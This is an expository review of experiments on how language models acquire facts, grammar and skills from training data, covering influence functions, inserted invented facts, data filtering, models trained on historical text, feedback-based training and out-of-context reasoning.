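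The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, explanations or code for computing slopes appeared among the top 100 documents in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas the influential documents for most factual questions differed from one question to the next. This overlap mostly disappeared in control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents outside the top 500 that contained answers to individual steps, so those answers were not missing from the sample. They conclude that the models learned procedures from text and applied them to new numbers.

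But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their scores also cover only pretraining, but the models that wrote the responses had also been fine-tuned on demonstrations. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to the fine-tuning stage and reports that hard mathematics examples and easy coding examples improved reasoning in both subjects. Demonstrations may therefore account for part of what Ruis and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

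The method itself is also in some doubt. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results across several tasks and suggests that earlier successes came from favourable case studies. Ruis and colleagues had checked their scores by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This is good evidence for the scores in fine-tuning, but the researchers could not repeat the check for pretraining.

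Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by scoring all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data for influence. Keyword search was better than the influence scores at finding passages that stated a fact. But passages chosen by influence raised the probability of the answer more when they trained the model on them for one more step. Some of these passages never stated the fact and instead strengthened general expectations, for example about common names. Because the most influential documents can lack the answer even for plain facts, its absence is weak evidence that the model is reasoning.

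Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in cases where they knew which text was responsible. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and looked for cases where only the exposed model had learned it. They then checked whether the influence scores identified those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many lacked the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that scores for single documents can miss the effect of a group, much as a document with many near-copies tends to score low on counterfactual memorization.

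## Experiments that insert invented facts

An invented fact is absent from a model's training data until researchers add it, and they decide how often it appears. If they choose at random which facts appear often, the frequent facts will on average be no better worded and no easier to guess than the rare ones.

Experimenters know every document that states an invented fact because they wrote them all. They have less control over a model's exposure to real facts. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers added documents about real facts to pretraining data and removed others. Adding documents consistently helped models learn a fact and removing them hindered it, but models still missed some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals. A model may learn a fact despite the removals because the search for documents to remove missed one that states it.

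### From an invented fact to a test question

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, built a set of 2,048 invented facts, the Fictional Knowledge Dataset. They wrote 64 templates for things such as companies, podcasts and tools, and had a language model produce 32 facts from each, mostly about things with made-up names. One of these facts was "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks."

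A second language model turned each fact into 200 to 300 short documents of about 20 tokens, in the style of blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. One of the Arqous documents recommends adding a little of the spice to soups and stews, and mentions in passing that it comes from celery stalks. The variety imitates how real facts are scattered around the web.

During pretraining, a program inserted these documents at random among ordinary web pages, with a probability chosen to give each fact a target number of exposures. In a typical run, facts with a target of 20 appeared 20.6 times on average (standard deviation 5), and facts with a target of 1,000 appeared about 1,012 times (standard deviation 32). Each fact has at most 300 documents, so many of them are repeated when a fact appears 1,000 times.

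The researchers then tested the model on each fact with five questions, each with four answer options. They generated the questions separately and kept them out of the training data. One question was whether Arqous comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach. The model didn't write an answer; a program calculated the probability it assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as its choice.

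### How accuracy rises with exposure

Gaber and colleagues trained models with 360 million parameters on text in a single language and varied the number of exposures. In English, accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had never read to 96% at the top of the curve. Most of the rise came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000. The curve is roughly logarithmic:

accuracy ≈ a · log(n + 1) + b

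Here n is the number of exposures, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of n adds about the same amount to accuracy, so going from 20 exposures to 40 helps about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Gaber and colleagues describe the 34% accuracy without exposure as "around chance", but guessing among four options would give 25%. The dataset has more than 10,000 questions in English, so the difference is probably not noise. Models may be able to guess some invented facts from common phrases. In the Arqous question, "celery stalks" is a much more common phrase than "carrot stalks" or "spinach stalks", so a model that has never heard of Arqous might still assign it the highest probability.

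This problem was much worse in a second dataset, built around people with common first and last names. Models scored 60% on these facts with no exposure and levelled off at about 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the models had read about real people with the same names, or that the generated questions were poor, so they interpret the dataset's results with caution.

### Forgetting between exposures

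In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages while training OLMo-7B, an open model, and measured the log probability it gave to the key words of each fact after every training step. These measurements show the effect of each exposure, whereas an exposure curve shows only the end result. The probability rose each time the model met the fact, then fell as it trained on other text. The model learned a fact if the gains built up faster than they decayed.

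A simple calculation shows why the spacing of exposures matters. Suppose that each exposure raises a fact's log probability by g, and that a fraction r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the gain just after each one approaches

g / (1 − r)

If g is 0.3 and r is 0.8, the gain approaches 1.5, which makes the fact about 4.5 times as probable as before. If the exposures come half as often, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the gain survives between them, so the limit drops to 0.83 and the fact becomes about 2.3 times as probable. These numbers are made up, and real forgetting is unlikely to follow such a simple rule. But if something like it holds, a rare fact could keep appearing throughout a very long training run without the model ever learning it well.

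Chang, Park and colleagues also compared repeating a passage word for word with rewording it each time. Exact repetition produced larger immediate gains but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached a similar level. These patterns held at every stage of OLMo-7B's pretraining that they examined. An early checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter model behaved differently, which may mean that a model needs some pretraining before it can retain new facts.

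Text repeated many times during training can still affect a model much later. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in a training run, then trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens. They could still detect an effect on questions that had appeared 144 times, but not on those that had appeared 12 or 36 times. They also detected an effect on questions that had appeared only four times. They suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with, which would make the weaker effects hard to interpret.

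### Adjusting exposure during training

Bordt and Pawelczyk used an algorithm that adjusts the number of exposures, which most insertion experiments fix in advance. They took four invented texts from Chang, Park and colleagues' dataset, used a language model to write 10,000 paraphrases of each, and wrote four questions per text. The original model, which had not been trained on the texts, gave the correct answers a very low probability.

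The target for the average probability of the correct answers rose in a straight line over the 100,000 training steps:

target at step s = 0.08 × s / 100,000

Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm compared the model's probability with the target. If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the algorithm halved the number. At step 50,000, for example, the target was 0.04, so the number went up if the probability was below 0.038 and down if it was above 0.042. Doubling and halving the number caused large swings in how many texts were inserted, so the researchers limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

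The final probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08. If the model's 25% accuracy comes from the same 16 questions, it got four right, so the figure is a very rough estimate. The algorithm inserted 26 million tokens in total, or about 0.003% of the training data for each text. These amounts are a poor guide to how much text a model needs in general, because the amount inserted varied throughout training and the small model that wrote the paraphrases may have produced uninformative ones.

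The figure is hard to compare with Gaber and colleagues' results because the tasks differed. A thousand of their 20-token documents (20,000 tokens, or 0.0003% of the data for their smaller model) were enough for about 96% accuracy, but their model had to recognize one short fact among four options. Bordt and Pawelczyk's had to produce answers about longer texts.

### Running several experiments at once

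Knowledge acquisition was one of ten experiments in Bordt and Pawelczyk's training run. The exposed model and its control started with the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, except for what the experiments changed. On benchmark questions outside the experiments, the exposed model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%, so the changes did little harm to general performance.

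Another of the experiments tested a skill instead of facts. The researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 generated arithmetic word problems that took at most ten steps to solve. They then gave both models new problems, with three worked examples in the prompt. On five-step problems, the exposed model scored 51.5% and the control 5.8%, compared with 4.3% for guessing. On 11-step problems, longer than any in the training data, the exposed model scored 7.2% and the control 4.6%. The exposed model had therefore learned a procedure that it could apply to new problems of familiar length and, to a small extent, to longer ones.

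To check whether the experiments interacted, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a checkpoint of the control model and trained it for a few more steps with about 1% of the data replaced by text from one experiment. They then measured the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeated this with the text from each of the other experiments, and then with the text from all ten together. In a table of the results, with the source of the text on one axis and the outcome on the other, a change outside the diagonal would indicate that one experiment's text affected another's outcome.

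Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on standard benchmarks, which were likely to affect one another. Training on the answers to one set of science questions, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points, so the method can detect interactions. When they applied it to the ten experiments, they found no significant interactions. The method doesn't suit the experiment on word-for-word memorization, and short runs might miss an interaction that builds up slowly. They also reproduced the results of five earlier studies within the same run, which is further evidence that the experiments did not disturb one another much.

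### Document style and model size

Kirchenbauer and colleagues made their invented documents longer and more like real web pages. They started with 100 short premises for fictional events. A language model expanded each premise into a structured outline of people, places and other details, then used the outline to write documents in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate and blog. The researchers continued training base models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. When they raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models seemed only to memorize the documents word for word.

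After training on the documents but no questions, larger models reached higher multiple-choice accuracy than smaller ones. They also fitted the training documents faster. But the 8-billion-parameter model improved almost as much on events it had not read about, so the larger models' advantage may come mostly from learning the general patterns of the documents.

Surprisingly, training on the structured outlines raised question accuracy the least, even though they state the facts most plainly and the models had memorized most of them. Varied documents worked better, and leaving out all the news stories or all the blog posts made little difference. The training set had fewer than 70 outlines, so at a fixed 5% of the mixture, the models trained on each outline far more often than on each document. Either the format or the repetition could have caused the poor result, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues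 acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effect of wording more cleanly in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as date of birth. A program chose every detail at random, from 67,200 possible birth dates and between 100 and 1,000 options for most other details. The model had to answer questions exactly, so it had almost no chance of guessing correctly.

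*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) summarises an earlier experiment by the same researchers. They pretrained a model on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of them, and tested it on questions about the rest. When pretraining included only one wording of each biography, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When it included five wordings of each, with the sentences in random order, the model answered over 96.6% correctly.

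Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish *storage* of knowledge from *extraction*. A model can store a biography well enough to continue it in its original wording and still fail to answer a question about it. One likely reason is that the model can predict each detail without linking it directly to the person's name. If a biography always has the same sentences in the same order, the model can use everything before the birthplace to predict it, including the birth date, but a question supplies only the name. Rewording the biography and shuffling its sentences changes the text before each detail, so the name becomes a more reliable clue.

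This seems to conflict with Chang, Park and colleagues' finding that repeated and reworded passages ended up at a similar level. But they measured changes in the probability of key words in a model that had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, while Allen-Zhu and Li required exact answers from a model trained on synthetic biographies. A fact can become more probable without becoming probable enough for the model to output it. The biography results are also consistent with those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose models memorized outlines but could make little use of them.

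### Does question practice count as feedback?

Allen-Zhu and Li also made the facts retrievable by mixing the questions and answers into pretraining instead of adding them later. The model then answered over 85% of the test questions correctly, even with only one wording of each biography. The test questions were about people who did not appear in the training questions, so the model must have learned their details from the biographies. Training on questions about some people had apparently changed how the model stored information about others.

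Training on practice questions looks like feedback in one sense, because the questions resemble the test, someone supplied the correct answers, and training moves the model's predictions towards them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a "study to pass the test" approach and consider it unlike the way people usually acquire knowledge.

In question practice, the model reads a question followed by the correct answer and trains on the text with the usual prediction loss, much like a student reading a worked solution. It produces no answer for anyone to judge. If prediction loss counts as feedback, then both question practice and training on the biographies involve feedback.

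It therefore seems best to treat question practice as exposure to a different kind of text, though it still affects what a study can show. If the practice includes the tested facts, the model may have learned them from the answers. If the practice covers only other people, the facts came from the biographies, but the practice taught the model how to retrieve them, so the score doesn't depend on the biographies alone. A control model should get the same practice without the biographies of the people in the test. Experimenters introduce feedback if they watch the model's scores and add practice where it does badly, as happened when Bordt and Pawelczyk's algorithm adjusted the number of paraphrases.

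### Transfer between languages

A model can fail on a fact because the question uses different words from the text it read, and a different language is an extreme case. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of text in two languages and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each, covering all 16 combinations. They then fitted a line to the accuracy in language A:

accuracy in A = α + β_A · (exposures in A) + β_B · (exposures in B)

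The ratio β_B / β_A is the effect of an exposure in the other language divided by the effect of an exposure in the language of the question. In one English–Arabic run, 1,000 exposures in English raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 points, while 1,000 exposures in Arabic raised it by about 0.3 points. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9%, with a 95% interval from −5.5% to 7.4%. For English and Russian, it was 1.9%.

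The researchers spelled each invented name phonetically in the other alphabet, so a model that reads about Arqous in Arabic may have no way of knowing that the English question is about the same spice. This could explain the weak transfer, but transfer was just as weak, at 1.3%, in the dataset with common human names, which a model could have seen in both alphabets. That dataset gives noisier results, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

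To find out why transfer failed, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Transfer between the copies was also close to zero, so it can fail even without differences in grammar or culture. They then made the copies share part of their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Transfer was 8.6% when the copies shared a fifth of each embedding and 82.7% when they shared half.

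This suggested a way to improve transfer between real languages by replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent while keeping the Arabic word order. Transfer rose to 12.6%. Replacing the words with unrelated English ones gave only 3.0%, and spelling Arabic phonetically in English letters gave −0.3%, so the shared tokens also had to have the same meanings.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the method of estimation. A straight line fits a logarithmic curve badly, so the researchers also tried a logarithmic model:

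| Training text | Model size | Linear estimate | Logarithmic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 0.09% |
| English and word-for-word Arabic | 360 million | 12.6% | 0.49% |
| English and word-for-word Arabic | 7 billion | 12.5% | 0.28% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% | 0.09% |
| Two copies of English, embeddings 99.9% shared | 360 million | 99.0% | 87.7% |

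The logarithmic model fits the data better, but Gaber and colleagues prefer the linear estimate because the logarithmic model can't cleanly separate the value of a foreign exposure from the shape of the curve. Both estimates show very weak transfer between English and Arabic, but they differ by a factor of about 25 on how much an exposure in word-for-word Arabic is worth to the smaller model. They also differ on whether transfer between ordinary English and Arabic improves with model size. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not be real.

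Gaber and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions, and exposure to a fact in one language barely helped the models recognize it in the other. Calderon and colleagues' finding that a model can recognize many facts it fails to recall can't explain this result, because multiple-choice questions test recognition.

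## Experiments that withhold text or add feedback

Experiments with invented facts show what a model can learn from added text, but not which parts of ordinary text it depends on. To test this, researchers can train a control model without one kind of text. They usually replace that text with other text, so that the control trains on as many tokens as the model it is compared with. In a related design, they keep the text and change the training signal, for example by adding a reward.

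### Removing a rare construction

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model needs to read examples of the construction in "a beautiful five days" to learn it. The phrase is acceptable, even though English normally puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days", and does not use "a" with a plural noun. The researchers trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up. They trained others on the same corpus without the 2,448 utterances, out of 11.5 million, that contained the construction.

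The test compared each phrase with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Each version got a score:

score = (1 / length) · log [ p(phrase | the words before it) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone) ]

Dividing by the word frequencies prevents a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common. A model passed an item if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones. None of the test phrases appeared in the corpus.

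Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald give 6.25% as the chance level, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But the same phrase is in all four comparisons, so if the five scores were in random order, that phrase would come first 20% of the time. Both pass rates are well above 20% too.

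Misra and Mahowald strengthened this evidence with a further comparison. They replaced every example of the construction in the corpus with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days" for "a beautiful five days". Models trained on this corpus passed 43% of the test items for the real construction, which had no examples in their data. They passed only 37% of the equivalent items for the scrambled form, although they had read more than 2,000 examples of it.

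The filter may have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in a final hand-checked sample. To see how much models could learn from a few missed examples, the researchers scrambled 300 of the 2,448 examples and left the rest unchanged. The resulting models did almost no better on the scrambled form than models that had never seen it, so missed examples probably don't explain the 47%.

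To find out what did, Misra and Mahowald removed other constructions along with this one. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference to the score. It fell substantially when they removed phrases such as "a few days", which combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences such as "six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. The corpus contained about 63,000 utterances of these two kinds, roughly 25 for every example of the construction itself.

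Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the score also fell when the researchers removed enough text to make the two equally common. Removing the same amount of text at random had less effect, so losing data does not fully explain the drops. The adjective result may reflect a shallow kind of learning, because that change also affected a model that only counts four-word sequences. However, the other removals had little effect on the counting model, and it failed every item on the main test.

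These related constructions mattered much less when the examples themselves stayed in the corpus. Models also gave higher scores to new phrases when the corpus contained about 1,200 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than when it contained the same number of more repetitive ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's models similarly benefited from reworded biographies.

In a 2024 study cited by Misra and Mahowald, Patil and colleagues applied this kind of filtering to more of English grammar and found that models succeeded on standard grammar tests partly by generalizing from other sentences. But such indirect evidence is not always enough. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions using constructions that a model learned only if it had read examples of them.

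### Removing specialist knowledge

Specialist facts are harder for a model to infer from other text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing biology that could be relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data could make an open model safer. Their models also show what happens when a subject is largely missing from pretraining. The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions on material that is a relatively harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

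The researchers first used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or about 8–9% of the training documents. It was deliberately broad. In one evaluation, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was not about the subject. The weak filter worked the same way for the first 500 billion tokens of training. For the last 50 billion, a second program checked the flagged documents and let many of them back in.

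O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. They repeated some of the text that remained after filtering so that both sets of models trained on 550 billion tokens.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Filtered subject, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
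| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

In the second row, a program computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. Neither filtered model did detectably better than the 25% expected from guessing, given a margin of error of about 2.6 points with 1,076 questions. When they could see all the options, both scored about 10 points above chance. Some of this was probably skill at multiple-choice tests, since always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, but some clues probably remained.

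General performance hardly changed. The 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably did not come from filtering, since the paper also reports a score of 51.9% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model. Each column comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence of an effect.

The filter may also have removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered models less familiar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on the filtered subject, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. Wang and Heckel had found that similar preparation removed most of the gap between the models they studied, but their preparation included reward.

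Further training also helps distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. When they trained both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. The unrelated text can't have taught the circuit-broken model these facts, so it must have kept them. The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning the filtered subject from two passes through 24,453 papers on it.

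The filtered models could still use the withheld information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. They had therefore learned to read technical biology from the text that remained after filtering. A filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it had not learned, which limits filtering as a safeguard.

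In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false information about the subject to a filtered model's training data. The model's score rose on several tests, although the researchers had expected it to fall. False documents should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the model became more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' model likewise improved on questions about fictional events that were not in its training data.

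Filtering works less well for general behaviour, such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly more resistant to training on harmful answers, and a few harmful examples in the prompt affected it more. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not for a style of response that needs no such knowledge. The grammar results fit this explanation, because the evidence for "a beautiful five days" was spread over tens of thousands of other sentences.

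### Models trained only on old text

A cutoff date is a much broader filter, since it removes everything written later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Their corpus has 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from one collection of digitized library books. Training covered the corpus about 2.6 times.

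Training a model only on old text can show that modern text is not necessary for a particular ability. Before any instruction tuning, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. The test is about a century newer than the training text, so the training text can't have included the questions unless modern text leaked into it.

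The reason the model does worse than modern ones is less clear. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on recent data, scored 77.4%, but it also had far more training text, without the scanning errors of old books. Modern tests also use language and situations that are uncommon in the older text the model was trained on. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1930, scored 55.8%. It is larger and had more training text, so the extra 17 years may have contributed little to the improvement.

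*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether open models give the period's own answer a higher probability than false or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie-1930 did so on 39.5% of the fill-in questions and 44.0% of those that tested knowledge and inference. Talkie web, a model of the same size that, as its name suggests, learned from web text, did so on 18.2% and 34.1%. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text did worse than commercial models. The commercial models' later training may explain this, so we can't conclude much about old text from that result.

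All these conclusions depend on keeping later text out of the corpus, which is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes. Luo and colleagues removed many of these, but acknowledge that no filter is likely to catch them all. They point to a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces "Digitized by Google". They also report that Talkie-1930 can name the US president of 1936. This suggests leakage, although Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a single correct answer could be a guess.

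To look for leakage more systematically, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable the models found them:

surprise = −log₂ p(description and year of the event) / length in bytes

Surprise rose for events after the historical models' cutoffs but stayed comparatively flat for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. The historical models therefore lack most later knowledge. But later events also involve new words and names, which would raise average surprise even if some modern documents had slipped into the training corpus, so the test is better at detecting heavy contamination than at ruling out a small leak.

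Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also introduce modern knowledge, because people today or modern models usually write the answers. Luo and colleagues built answers from passages in the old texts and rejected any answer that used a word not found in its passage, apart from a short list of function words. However, Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model judged which examples to keep. Testing the base model is therefore a safer way to support claims about what a model learned from old text.

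### Prediction and feedback in an artificial language

Researchers can also hold the text roughly constant and change the training signal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, did this with Brocanto2, an invented language with 13 words and a small grammar. For seven days, 102 adults listened to phrases and sentences in this language without being told the rules. They judged whether each was grammatical and saw whether they were right. The researchers scanned the adults' brains on the first day and tested them on new sentences on the last day.

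The researchers also trained small models with nearly identical designs but different objectives. The prediction model learned to predict the next token of grammatical sentences. The feedback model learned from correct labels to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A combined model did both. At its best checkpoint, the prediction model produced new grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the combined model did so 96% of the time. The feedback model classified every test sentence correctly, and the combined model classified 97% correctly.

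The label resembles the feedback that the participants got, because it corrects a judgement. But learning to give a high probability to one of two labels is mathematically much the same as predicting the next token from a vocabulary of two. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for its judgements. Its accuracy averaged about 96% over ten runs.

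Yang and colleagues measured how differently each model represented each pair of sentences, and how much the participants' brain activity differed between the same two sentences. They then tested how well each model's pattern of differences predicted the brain's. The prediction model explained the largest share of the brain data that no other model could account for, even though the participants were learning from feedback. Its map of matching brain regions also stayed nearly the same when the researchers retrained it from new random starts (a correlation of about 0.86), while the feedback model's maps varied widely (about 0.12). The reward-trained model showed no significant match with brain activity.

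Brain activity that matched the feedback model seemed more useful than activity that matched the prediction model for predicting which people would learn best. Yang and colleagues built a separate model for each participant from that person's early answers and brain activity. With the answers alone, the predicted final scores correlated with the real ones at 0.27. Adding the activity that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched the prediction model gave no significant improvement. This advantage may depend on the method, because an ordinary regression that predicted scores for people outside its training data did about equally well with either kind of activity, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.26.

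Only the feedback and combined models saw ungrammatical sentences, so either those sentences or the labels could have caused the differences between models. As a partial check, Yang and colleagues doubled the prediction model's data from 144 to 288 items by adding corrected versions of the ungrammatical sentences. Its match with the brain stayed the same, and its share of new grammatical sentences rose to 94%, 2 percentage points below the combined model. This control matches the amount of text but still leaves out the ungrammatical sentences. A closer control would train the prediction model on those sentences too, without labels.

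In the brain comparison, a model trained on prediction came to organize sentences in a way that resembles brain activity on the first day, but people may reach a similar organization by other means. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim that prediction is necessary or sufficient for people to learn a language.

### Rewarding models with caregivers' responses

Parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but their responses may indicate whether a sentence was well formed. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tested which kinds of response carry useful information. They first trained small models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children, leaving out everything the children said. These models learned from exposure alone and served as the baseline.

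The researchers then scored each adult response in the recorded conversations for one type of feedback. They trained a separate network to predict that score from the child's utterance, and used its predictions to reward the small models' own utterances in reinforcement learning.

One type of feedback, *structural alignment*, measures how much of the child's sentence structure the adult reuses. Liu and colleagues label each word with its part of speech, list the adjacent pairs in each sentence and compute

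alignment = number of pairs in both sentences / number of pairs in the longer list

Suppose a child says "he is a turtle" and an adult replies "she is a big duck". The child's pairs are pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. The adult's are pronoun–verb, verb–article, article–adjective and adjective–noun. Two pairs match, and the longer list has four, so the alignment is 0.5.

The table shows the estimated change from the baseline in the probability that an utterance was grammatical, adjusted for its length and the rate of made-up words.

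| Reward based on | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the child's sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Requests for clarification, such as "huh?" | +5.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Acknowledgments, such as "okay" | +1.7 points (not significant) | +1.7 points (not significant) |
| Warmth and approval | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
| Similarity in meaning | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

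A request for clarification counted against an utterance, and the other responses counted in its favour. Liu and colleagues suggest that adults more often reuse a child's structure when the sentence is well formed, so rewarding reuse favours good grammar even if the adult isn't trying to teach. Rewarding similarity in meaning may have the opposite effect, because adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. The correction is close in meaning to the faulty sentence, so the faulty sentence receives a high reward.

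None of these rewards consistently improved scores on two standard tests, which check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The models may therefore have learned to stick to sentences they could already produce correctly. Examples from the model rewarded for structural alignment include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", which are simpler than baseline utterances such as "you want to look at some more pictures?" If so, the models' performance, in Tolman's sense, would have changed with little new learning. Liu and colleagues think it is too early to conclude this, because the tests only partly cover the kinds of error children make.

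An idealized reward for correct grammar improved the scores on both tests. But the network that gave this reward had been trained on the test sentences, so the reward could pass information about them to the model. The result shows that the procedure can change these scores, but not that a model would generalize to new sentences.

Here too, the conditions differed in more than feedback. The rewarded models trained for up to 6,000 extra steps, mostly on their own utterances, while the baseline had no equivalent training. The rewards also drew on children's speech, which the baseline was never trained on, and the scoring networks started from a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Extra training alone can't explain why some rewards helped and others did harm, since the procedure was otherwise the same. But without a control that received random rewards, we can't tell how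 much of each change came from the caregivers' responses and how much from training the model on its own output.

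## Experiments that test inference across training documents

Most of the training text in the experiments so far either stated the tested fact or gave direct examples of the tested skill. A model may also reach conclusions that no training document states. In *out-of-context reasoning*, it draws such a conclusion from information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to answer immediately who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and his prize that year. Evans acknowledges that we often can't be sure the model didn't memorize the answer. Experimenters can rule out memorization by training the model on invented facts.

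### The Pangolin chatbot

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) introduced the term in this sense and the best-known test of it. The researchers made up seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. In one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, but the training documents included no examples of its replies. The researchers then gave the model a question in English, addressed to Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to use the description from its training.

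At first this failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest version of GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They checked by hand that no paraphrase included an example of the behaviour. Training on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies had also worked only when the wording varied.

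The researchers also added examples of three other chatbots behaving as described, which might teach a model that descriptions predict behaviour. Without paraphrases, these examples did not raise accuracy above the untrained model's.

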